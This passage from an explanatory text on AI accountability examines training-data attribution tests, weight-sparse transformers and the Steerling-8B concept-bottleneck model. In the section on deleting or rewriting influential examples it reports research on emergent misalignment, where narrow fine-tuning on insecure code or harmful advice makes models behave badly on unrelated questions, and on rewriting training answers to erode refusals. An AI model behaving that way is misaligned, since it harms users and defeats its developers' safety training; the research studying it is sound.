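| Counterfactual search | Answers; gradients make it faster | A distance and a list of allowed changes |
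| Token sensitivity | Many sampled answers to each prompt | An embedding model |
| Investigator agent | Conversations, ideally with control of the system prompt | Another language model |
| Classifier probe | Activations | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations on a large amount of text | Computing power for training |
| Activation oracle, natural-language autoencoder | Activations | A second model trained to read them |
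| Amnesic probing, activation patching | Permission to change activations during a run | A direction to test |

A refused applicant normally has none of this access, because she has only sent one input and received one output. An outside auditor who can run the model can use the first six methods, but if the lender's system returns only "approved" or "refused", LIME and SHAP get much less information from each output. A counterfactual search still works. The auditor also has to be able to send invented cases, which is impossible if the system accepts only real customers.

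The auditor needs the model's internals for the remaining methods. Anyone with enough computing power can get them from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. Only the developer can provide them for a closed model, so a lender that rents one may not have them.

All of these methods also require the version of the model that made the decision. If the agency updated its system after refusing the applicant, running the current version shows what would happen to her today. To explain the refusal, the agency needs to have kept the old version and the exact input that version received.

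## Retraining experiments on training-data attribution

Researchers test a claim about training data by changing the data, training again and comparing the two models. Running a finished model on new inputs can't show how it would have turned out with different data.

Suppose an attribution method identifies 50 records as having done the most to lower an applicant's credit score. To test this, researchers delete those records, train a new model and score her again. Deleting any 50 records would change her score a little, so they also delete 50 random records, several times over, to see how much change to expect by chance. The test supports the attribution if deleting the identified records raises her score clearly more than the random deletions do. Ideally, every model starts from the same parameters and is trained on the remaining data in the same order. Otherwise, part of the difference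 comes from the randomness of training.

Researchers can also count the highlighted examples twice, rewrite them, or train on them alone. These changes test different claims, and which one researchers choose can determine whether an attribution method appears to work.

### The linear datamodelling score

Deleting the top 50 records tests only the highest-scoring examples. The linear datamodelling score, introduced in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), tests all of a method's scores together. Researchers train a separate model on each of many random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time. They then compare each model's actual output on the query with a predicted output, which is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.

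Write Sⱼ for the j-th subset, τᵢ for the score of example i (positive if including it should raise the output), and f(q; θ(Sⱼ)) for the output on query q of the model trained on Sⱼ. The linear datamodelling score is

ρ(Σ_{i in Sⱼ} τᵢ, f(q; θ(Sⱼ))), taken over all the subsets

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the same order as the actual outputs, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The score's name comes from datamodels, which are formulas that predict a model's output from the list of examples used to train it. The score is "linear" because the prediction is a plain sum.

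The three debts of 1, 2 and 9 thousand euros make a small example. The model predicts their mean, and each subset leaves one debt out:

| Debts used in training | Output predicted by the influence function | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 9 | 4.67 | 5 |
| 2 and 9 | 5 | 5.5 |

The influence function ranks the subsets correctly, so it gets a perfect score of 1, but its prediction for the debts of 1 and 2 is more than 50% too high. A method with a high score ranks changes to the data well, but its estimate of the effect of any one change can still be badly off.

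Random subsets also differ from the changes people argue about in a dispute. A random half of the data contains roughly half of every large supplier's records, so the score provides little evidence of what would happen if one supplier's whole file were removed. Testing a hundred subsets also takes a hundred training runs, or several hundred if researchers repeat each run to average out the randomness in training.

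### Early tests

Koh and Liang ran the simplest version of the experiment in 2017, removing one example at a time from the training data of a model that classified handwritten digits. For logistic regression, their estimates closely matched the effects of retraining. For a small neural network, the correlation between the estimates and the actual effects was 0.86. They also tested whether the estimates could help find wrong labels by flipping a tenth of the labels in a collection of spam and genuine emails. Checking the emails in order of influence uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking them at random.

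*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. It could vary significantly between test cases, so an auditor who had checked the method on a few cases had little reason to trust it on the next. The response function that Bae and colleagues described two years later explained much of the disagreement between the estimates and retraining, but it didn't make influence functions better at predicting the effect of deleting a record and training again.

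*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* then applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Retraining models of that size for each example was infeasible, so the researchers checked their approximation against the response function in much smaller models and examined the top-ranked texts by eye. For smaller models, these texts mostly shared words with the query, while for larger ones they were related to it more abstractly. But the scores dropped to nearly zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases, so a training text could state the right fact and still be scored as having almost no influence.

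Examining texts by eye can mislead, because a reader can find some connection between almost any two texts. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier tests on the pretraining data of language models never explicitly verified that the highlighted examples had the property that mattered. A text may score highly because it shares some other feature with the query.

### Training with and without a known property

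In one experiment, Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that a model should be able to learn only from certain sentences, and removed those sentences from the training data. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model learned a property, the removed sentences probably taught it, and a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

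The models had the same design as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The largest had 356 million parameters and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. The researchers tested each one with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the pattern. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would get about 50% of the pairs right.

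For each pair that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, the researchers ranked the training sentences by how much more they supported the grammatical sentence than the ungrammatical one. They then counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern. These are the results for the models trained on the most data:

| Pattern | Pairs right, full model | Pairs right, filtered model | Top ten with the pattern: K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
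|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |

K-FAC, which approximates the curvature most closely, did best on all four patterns. But its success ranged from 86% to 30%, and a user can't tell from a list of scores which kind of case she has.

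BM25, the word-search method, found sentences with the "himself" pattern every time. This was an easy test for a word search, because the researchers had defined the pattern by the presence of words such as "himself". BM25 matched the best attribution method on "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two patterns.

Many of the sentences without the pattern were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both link a boy to a masculine word. So a miss in this test isn't necessarily a mistake by the attribution method. The retraining measures the effect of the removed sentences as a group. Testing whether the top ten for a given query had any effect would require deleting those ten and training again.

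The ranking also relied on comparing support for a right sentence with support for a wrong one, and a user often won't know the wrong one. Ranking by support for the right sentence alone worked about as well for "There are few cars" and "Which girls ran?", but much worse for "himself" and "anymore".

### Facts are harder to trace

The same researchers tested whether attribution could find the sources of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model picked the right answer from a list of candidates under three different wordings. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence that named both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two if that name was fairly rare in the data.

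The filtering changed the model surprisingly little. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported well enough to test. A new model trained on the filtered data still got 398 of those 659 right. It also got 158 right that the first model had got wrong, perhaps because the filtering removed competing answers. With "Warsaw" gone from the data, for instance, the model could choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

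The 398 facts make it harder to hold a publisher responsible for a model's claim, because removing the sentences that seemed to state a fact often didn't stop the model from producing it. The model may have guessed the fact from what such answers usually look like, or inferred it from related facts. The filter may also have missed sentences that used other names for the same things.

That left 261 facts that only the full model had learned. At most 26% of the top ten sentences for these facts named both entities. For a model trained on a different collection of texts, with 52 such facts, the figure was at most 35%. TrackStar did best here, with K-FAC close behind.

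With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. A sentence that mentions Paris without France can't teach a model that Paris is the capital of France, but it can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. Sentences with one name are also far more common than sentences with both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top ten. The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

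BM25, a word-search method, did worse than the best attribution method on facts, but the set-up put it at a disadvantage. Because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ by only one word, BM25 searched for "France" alone. It improved substantially when the researchers gave it only the correct sentence.

Some of the results may be noise. The researchers trained each model only once, and although the full and filtered models started from the same parameters, they saw their data in different orders. In the "himself" test, the full model was right and the filtered model wrong on 354 pairs, while the reverse was true on 103. If chance produced most of those 103, it probably produced a good number of the 354 as well. The filters were also imprecise. A hand check of the filter for "Which girls ran?" found that 38% of the sentences it caught didn't have the pattern, and that it missed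 38% of those that did. All the models were small, and the researchers ran attribution on only a sample of the training sentences.

### Fact tracing in larger models

Other researchers have tried to trace facts in larger models that they couldn't retrain from scratch. Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, searched more than 160 billion tokens of training data for the sources of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. They measured a retrieved text's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and checking how much more likely the answer became. TrackStar was best at finding texts that made the answer more likely, while BM25 was better at finding texts that stated the fact.

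The two goals became more closely aligned as the models grew and trained on more data, which suggests that the results for GPT-2-sized models may be too pessimistic about larger ones. But the effect of giving a finished model one extra training step on a text isn't the same as the effect the text had during the original training, when the model may have seen it early and among thousands of similar texts.

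Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank training documents by their influence on the outputs of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a document supporting the fact in question appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases. Checking 500 documents by hand for every disputed answer would take days, and about half the time or more, none of them would support the fact. For reasoning questions, the influential documents tended to show how to solve similar problems rather than contain the answer, so it may make little sense to blame one document for a wrong calculation.

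In a 2022 experiment, Akyürek and colleagues taught a language model facts that it had previously got wrong, so they knew which training texts the facts came from. BM25 again found those texts more reliably than TracIn or a comparison of embeddings. Tools such as OLMoTrace, which searches a model's training data for passages that match its output, also rely on matching text.

### Twelve methods, different lists

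When retraining is too expensive, an auditor might hope that different attribution methods at least agree with each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families. The families score training examples by gradients, by the model's internal states, by embeddings from a separate model, or by shared words. The tests covered 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. (Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller dataset, often to teach a model how to respond to requests.)

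Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. In one test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gets 50%. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently exceeded 75% accuracy. Between families, only pairings of shared-word methods with embedding methods exceeded 65%. The pattern was similar across models and tasks.

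Influence functions and plain gradient similarity, which belong to the same family, did well on Schoenegger and Roth's pairwise test, although the average correlation between their rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the two methods agree on which of two documents matters more. The test doesn't establish this, because it fits a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight reverses the order. Two methods that ranked all documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore pass perfectly. The methods could agree on some queries and contradict each other on others, which would matter to someone asking whether a record counted for or against her.

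Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and the researchers didn't retrain any models to find out. Schoenegger and Roth warn that when methods disagree, someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their preferred claim about the data. For example, a developer accused of using an author's books could run all 12 methods and publish the ranking that places her books lowest. A court could guard against this by having both sides agree on a method before anyone sees the results.

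### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

If influential examples shape a model's behaviour, deleting them should change it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

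They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by how much each should encourage abstention, then took the top and bottom 2.5%. For each group, they tried deleting the examples, counting them twice, and keeping the questions but rewriting the answers. They retrained from the same base model each time, with the data in the same order, and made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison.

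Deleting or double-counting the examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Varying the amount of extra weight didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the examples' answers worked much better. The models abstained more often when the new answers declined to respond and less often when the new answers responded, and these changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

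A similar contrast appeared in whether a 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. On the HarmBench test, where a higher score is safer, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered this to 0.825, a smaller drop than deleting random examples caused (to 0.806). Rewriting their answers to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. On another safety test, however, rewriting random examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting the selected ones (0.334). Some of the effect therefore comes from the new answers, regardless of which examples receive them.

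Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can help find useful places to intervene even when they don't predict the effect of deletion. This makes the scores more useful for repairing a model than for assigning blame. If someone rewrites a training example to encourage bad behaviour and the model then behaves badly, the new text caused the change, but that is no evidence that the original text had caused anything. To blame the original supplier, an auditor would need to show that the model behaves better without that supplier's text, and the scores did poorly at predicting the effects of deletion.

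Deletion can work when the harmful data make up a large, distinct part of the training set. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Half of each dataset was ordinary examples and half was bad ones, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. They ranked the examples by score, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had another language model rate its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

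Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the rating. Training on only the top 10–20% could make the model worse than training on the whole dataset. For the insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on only the top-scoring part.

Redundancy probably explains the difference from the abstention experiment. After a small deletion from an ordinary dataset, plenty of examples remain that have much the same effect on the model. Kowal and colleagues had planted the cause in their datasets themselves and could remove a large share of it. A real dispute about a few records among millions looks more like the small deletion from an ordinary dataset.

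### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Kowal and colleagues' main proposal is to trace a concept instead of a single answer. The training examples that an ordinary influence function highlights for an answer may share its topic or wording without sharing the quality that made it objectionable. The new method starts from a direction v in the model's activations that represents the concept, such as one found by a linear probe. It then replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of v · a(q), a measure of how strongly the query activates the concept.

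In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon and commenting on identity checks and free speech. The ordinary method highlighted training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The concept method highlighted examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, mostly from the bad half of the data. The concept method also did better than the ordinary method in the retraining tests on all four datasets.

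A much simpler version measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function, and in many cases it was about as good. But it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in a dataset of mathematical mistakes that looked nothing like the behaviour they produced.

The researchers also tried the methods on real conversations that volunteers had written for training assistants. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the simple method ranked safest produced the same instruction score of 67, but an "evil" rating of 0.8.

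Using the method to hold someone accountable is harder, because whoever defines the concept also influences which data are blamed. Two auditors with different examples of "evil" would find different directions in the activations and could produce different lists of training data. An applicant who wants to know why she received a particular answer would learn only which data encouraged that general kind of answer.

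### Very large models and outsiders without the data

Even the small models in the controlled study took 1,730 hours of graphics-processor time, including failed runs, so training a leading language model from scratch for every disputed answer isn't feasible. An auditor could retrain a smaller model on the same data, but attribution results change with model size, so the smaller model might have learned the behaviour from different texts. Repeating only the fine-tuning is more practical and can show what the fine-tuning data did, but it can't trace anything the model learned earlier.

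All of these experiments also measured averages over many questions or pairs of sentences, whereas someone harmed by a model may need to explain a single answer. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it might not repeat that answer even with the same training data. If the answer disappears after a text is deleted, that is only weak evidence that the text caused it. Retraining can show at most that the answer became more or less probable, and for a reliable estimate an auditor would have to retrain several times with and without the disputed text.

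An outsider without the training data can't run a retraining experiment, because she can't delete records she doesn't have. Nor can she check that the developer deleted them. A court or regulator could order the developer to run the experiment under supervision, with the records to delete, the measure and the size of effect that would count agreed in advance. This would work only if the developer had kept the data, the starting parameters and the order of the examples from the original run.

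## Comparisons of interpretable and opaque models

An interpretable model may make more mistakes than an opaque one, need more computing power, or take longer to build. The size of these drawbacks depends mostly on the kind of data.

### Small margins on tabular data

Rudin claims that, for tables of named inputs, a careful search will often find an interpretable model about as accurate as an opaque one. A lender can test this on its own records by training both kinds of model on the same data and counting their mistakes on cases neither has seen. It has to put equal effort into both, because tuning one badly makes the other look better by comparison.

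Small differences in such tests are hard to interpret. Suppose the opaque model gets 82% of 1,000 test cases right and the readable one gets 81%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a different thousand applicants could easily reverse the order. An average over many public datasets is steadier, but the lender can't tell from it which model is better for its own customers.

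A readable model may be the better choice even if it really is less accurate, because it can help people find errors in their records. Suppose the opaque model misjudges 1,800 of 10,000 applicants and the readable one misjudges 1,900. If 150 of those 1,900 can see from the formula that a false entry caused their refusal, and get it corrected, the readable model's mistakes fall to 1,750. Some people refused by the opaque model might also get their records corrected, but they would have less information to go on. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure this benefit, because it doesn't allow for records being corrected after a decision.

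No known small formula performs comparably to a large language model, so developers have tried to make part of a large network readable. OpenAI has restricted the connections inside the network, while Guide Labs has added a layer of named concepts at the end.

### Language models with few connections

In an ordinary "dense" language model, a single weight can contribute to many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to say what the weight is for. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) aimed to make the few remaining connections easier to follow by forcing most weights to zero during training.

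To compare sparse and dense models, the researchers looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do one task by themselves, such as choosing the right closing bracket in a line of code. They pruned each model, removing everything the task didn't need, and measured what was left. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with a comparable loss on its training text.

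A small circuit that can do a task isn't necessarily what the network normally uses, because another part might do the same job. The researchers therefore also ran the test in reverse, removing only the circuit. Performance fell severely, so the network did depend on the circuit. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a successful probe.

The result covers only simple behaviours. A loan recommendation draws on many of them at once, and its circuit may be too large for anyone to read even at a sixteenth of the size.

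*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which wasn't true of dense models. The tests covered a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model.

Matching the models by loss makes the comparison of circuits fair, but it doesn't show whether the sparse model had to be much larger or train for much longer to reach that loss. Holding weights at zero removes whatever they could have learned, and it saves little time unless the software can skip them, because ordinary graphics processors are built to multiply full tables of numbers. *Individual Parameters* describes weight-sparse models as retaining only "some" language-modelling capability.

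OpenAI's researchers also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which are linear maps that convert the activations of one model into those of the other. They trained for good text predictions even when some layers came from the sparse model and some from the dense one. If this worked well on a large scale, a developer could keep its opaque model and study the more interpretable sparse one. But the sparse model would then be a kind of surrogate and, as with other surrogates, it would be uncertain whether it matched the original.

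### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs released its model, which has about 8 billion parameters, in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company, later described it in detail. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), which diagrams the model's structure, calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

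Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but a diffusion model learns to fill in masked (hidden) tokens. Steerling generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model first fills in the positions where its predictions have the highest confidence.

For each position, the network ends with a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 activations. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a list of weights W_y to get a score for each possible token y, known as a logit. The token with the highest logit is the most probable. Steerling inserts a concept module just before this step, which splits h into three parts:

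h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is a sum over 33,732 named concepts. Each has a direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, multiplied by a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present.
- û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model works out for itself during training.
- ε is whatever remains.

Because the final step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

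logit of y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

In a version with two activations instead of 4,096, suppose h is (3, 2) and the weights for the word "refused" are (2, 1), so its logit is 8. The concept "late payment" has a score of 0.9 and a direction of (2, 0), so it supplies (1.8, 0) of h and contributes 3.6 to the logit. The unnamed concepts supply (0.7, 1.5) and contribute 2.9. The remainder, (0.5, 0.5), contributes 1.5, and 3.6 + 2.9 + 1.5 = 8.

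Madsen and colleagues correctly emphasise that this split involves no approximation, but the parts would add up however badly the concepts were chosen, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. If "late payment" had the arbitrary direction (0, 1), it would contribute 0.9 and the remainder 4.2, and the total would still be 8. The split is informative only if the named concepts account for much of the logit and their names are accurate.

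Training minimises the loss on the masked tokens plus three further terms, all with equal weight in the main training run. The first penalises concept scores that disagree with the labels on the text, the second trains the unnamed concepts to cover what the labelled ones leave out, and the third penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Training also randomly drops the remainder so that the model doesn't rely on it too heavily.

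The labels belong to passages rather than single tokens. The model therefore combines its scores for a concept into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

Here kₜ is the score at masked token t. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

### Labelling over a trillion tokens

Guide Labs built its own list of concepts because none existed on the scale it wanted. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model attach short tags to each passage, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the remaining clusters, and several rounds of merging left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled about 11 billion passages, containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

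This took a lot of design work but probably not much computing power. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters, and running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so labelling 1.5 trillion tokens needed about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is between 2% and 3% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations that Madsen and colleagues report for training Steerling.

The labels are rough. A language model rated a sample of them from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is weakly present in the passage and 3 means it is moderately present. The average rating was 2.94. This may be slightly too low, because people who rated small samples at earlier stages of the process gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the language model did.

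The choice of concepts matters more for accountability. Most of the 33,732 concepts are topics of text, and 38% fall under science. Only about 80 describe tone, 38 are references to demographic groups, and 8 relate to alignment. If a loan assistant built on Steerling wrote a refusal letter, the top concepts might be "loan applications" and "credit history". These would show the letter's subject, which the applicant already knows, but not why the assistant recommended refusal.

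### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure "concept contribution" as

(|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y|) / (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y|)

and average it over many predictions. It was 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after fine-tuning to follow instructions. It would be easy to read this as "88% of the prediction comes from concepts people can understand", but the figure counts the named and unnamed concepts together. In the toy example, it is (3.6 + 2.9)/8, or 81%, although "late payment" contributes only 45%. If all but 1% of the logit's magnitude had come from unnamed concepts and the rest from named ones, the figure would be 100%.

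Using absolute values can also overstate the concepts' net effect. Suppose the named concepts contribute +10, the unnamed ones −10, and the remainder +2. The concept contribution is 20/22, or 91%, even though the two concept parts cancel out and the final logit equals the remainder.

To keep explanations short, the later stages of training allow at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position. The full list of concepts behind a prediction could therefore include four unnamed concepts for every named one.

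Madsen and colleagues tested whether Guide Labs could remove the remainder, using a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Concept contribution rose to 1 by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, so they kept the remainder. This is direct evidence that readability lowers accuracy, because it compares two versions of the same model. Accuracy was lower even though the version without a remainder could still use its unnamed concepts.

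The named and unnamed parts can also hold the same information. The measure of overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training but rose to 2.86 after fine-tuning to follow instructions, so the version people would talk to had the most overlap. This overlap makes suppressing a named concept such as "nationality" a less reliable test, as side channels do in other concept bottlenecks.

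### Whether the names fit

Madsen and colleagues checked the concept names with people in two stages. They drew up a list of words for each concept, ranked by "lift":

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

The lift of word w for concept c is how many times more common w is in passages labelled with c than in passages generally. A word that makes up 1% of the words in passages about mortgages but 0.01% overall has a lift of 100.

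In the first stage, nine people tried to name 100 concepts from the word lists alone. Several people saw each list, giving 303 responses in total. In 55% of responses, they judged that the list clearly formed a recognisable concept; in 27% they judged it borderline, and in 17% incoherent. In the second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

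| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' language model | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

The machine-written names did well, and the raters clearly weren't accepting just any plausible phrase. But the word lists came from the labelled text, not from the finished model, so while the study shows that "mortgages" is a good name for a group of passages, it can't show that the model's "mortgages" score responds only to mortgages.

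A separate test comes closer to this by asking a language model how well a concept's name matches the tokens whose logits the concept's direction raises most. The base model averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with significant off-topic items and 4 means mostly right with minor noise. The concepts could still have leakage, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender.

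One of their small experiments shows why accuracy tests won't catch this. For much of training, the model's final step sometimes receives the correct concept labels instead of the model's own scores. When the researchers phased the correct labels out completely during the main training run, accuracy was unaffected, but the match between names and tokens stalled near 2.6 instead of climbing to about 3.7. Two models can therefore predict text equally well while one has much less reliable names. (Steerling kept using some correct labels until the second stage of training, and its names held up when they were withdrawn.)

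### Changing a concept and watching the output

If a concept affects the output, strengthening it (called steering) should change what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the activations in the network's later layers. They then had a language model give the resulting text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for quality.

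After the main training run, steering worked unreliably. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed. They added a short phase that trained the model to respond to steering, and tested 72 randomly chosen concepts before and after the second stage of training:

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
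| First stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The combined score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either score is low. Steering with the directions clearly changed the text. But describing the concept in the prompt had already done about as well overall before the extra training, and it produced better writing.

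Correcting a model's wrong answer is harder than changing the topic it writes about. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study from outside the company, tested Steerling alongside Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. Steerling's software let the researchers overwrite its concept scores with values they chose. The study concludes in its title that such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". However, it describes all 33,732 of Steerling's concepts as medical, but only about 8% are. If the researchers relied on that assumption when choosing which concepts to change, their result may partly reflect a poor choice of concepts.

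Other outsiders can repeat tests of this kind because Guide Labs has published the model's parameters. They can't easily check how Guide Labs trained it, because the public software only runs the model and doesn't include the training code.

### Highlighting the prompt

Steerling also uses Integrated Gradients to score each prompt token for its effect on the output. This method needs a baseline that represents a missing token. Ordinary language models aren't trained on missing tokens, so any baseline gives them an input unlike those in their training. Steerling can use the mask as its baseline because the mask appears constantly in its training, where the model has learned to process it as missing information.

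This is an advantage, but Integrated Gradients doesn't fully use it. Its path from the mask to the actual token runs through blends of the two, which the model never saw in training. The impossibility result of Bilodeau and colleagues also covers Integrated Gradients, whatever the baseline. An auditor could avoid both problems by masking a token, running the model again and comparing the outputs. That would test a true counterfactual on an input the model has learned to handle.

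### Similar text is not influential text

Guide Labs advertises that Steerling can trace its output to its training data. In practice, the feature retrieves similar text. It turns a passage of the output into a list of numbers, compares this with stored lists for about 11 billion training passages, and returns the closest matches. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to measure training influence, which would be intractable for a model this size. Elsewhere, however, they introduce the feature as a way to find which examples were "most influential".

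Their definition requires comparing texts as Steerling itself represents them, but a different model produced the stored lists. A small network, with about 15 million parameters, converts Steerling's activations into that other model's format. Two passages can therefore count as similar because the other model, or the converting network, gives them similar representations.

The feature has passed one test of retrieval accuracy. The researchers took 1,000 passages from the index and searched for them. In 96.8% of cases, the passage itself appeared among the top ten results. This shows that compressing the index did little damage, but the test did not measure whether the retrieved passages affected the output.

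An author might still find the retrieval feature useful, since it could reveal that her book was in the training data. Showing that the book changed what the model wrote would require an influence method or a retraining experiment. Guide Labs says the lightweight public release doesn't directly support retrieval, so she would have to ask the company.

### What the concept module costs

The best way to measure the cost of readability is to train the same model with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this for small models, using both ordinary next-token models and diffusion models. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the compute used to train it:

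L(C) = a × C^α

C is the number of arithmetic operations, and α is negative, so the loss falls as C rises. For next-token models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. A tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the same increase cut the loss by about 11% without the module and 15% with it.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. The results show no sign that the gap grows, but it isn't quite fixed in their formulas, because different values of α make it change with compute. Taken literally, the formulas predict that models with the module would eventually overtake those without it, which the researchers don't believe either. The module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which held those models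 back and made improvement with scale look faster than it was.

The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The planned budgets for the small models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The models with and without the module overlap only from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations. Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, 760 times as many as the largest model without the module.

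They could still check whether the small models with the module predicted Steerling's loss. The best formula gave 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is close for such a long extrapolation, but Steerling did worse than the formula predicted. The difference of 0.11 means that it gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability, on average, than expected.

For a model of Steerling's full size, Madsen and colleagues compare it with other developers' models. These are the average scores on seven tests for the base models and six partly different tests for the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions:

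| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

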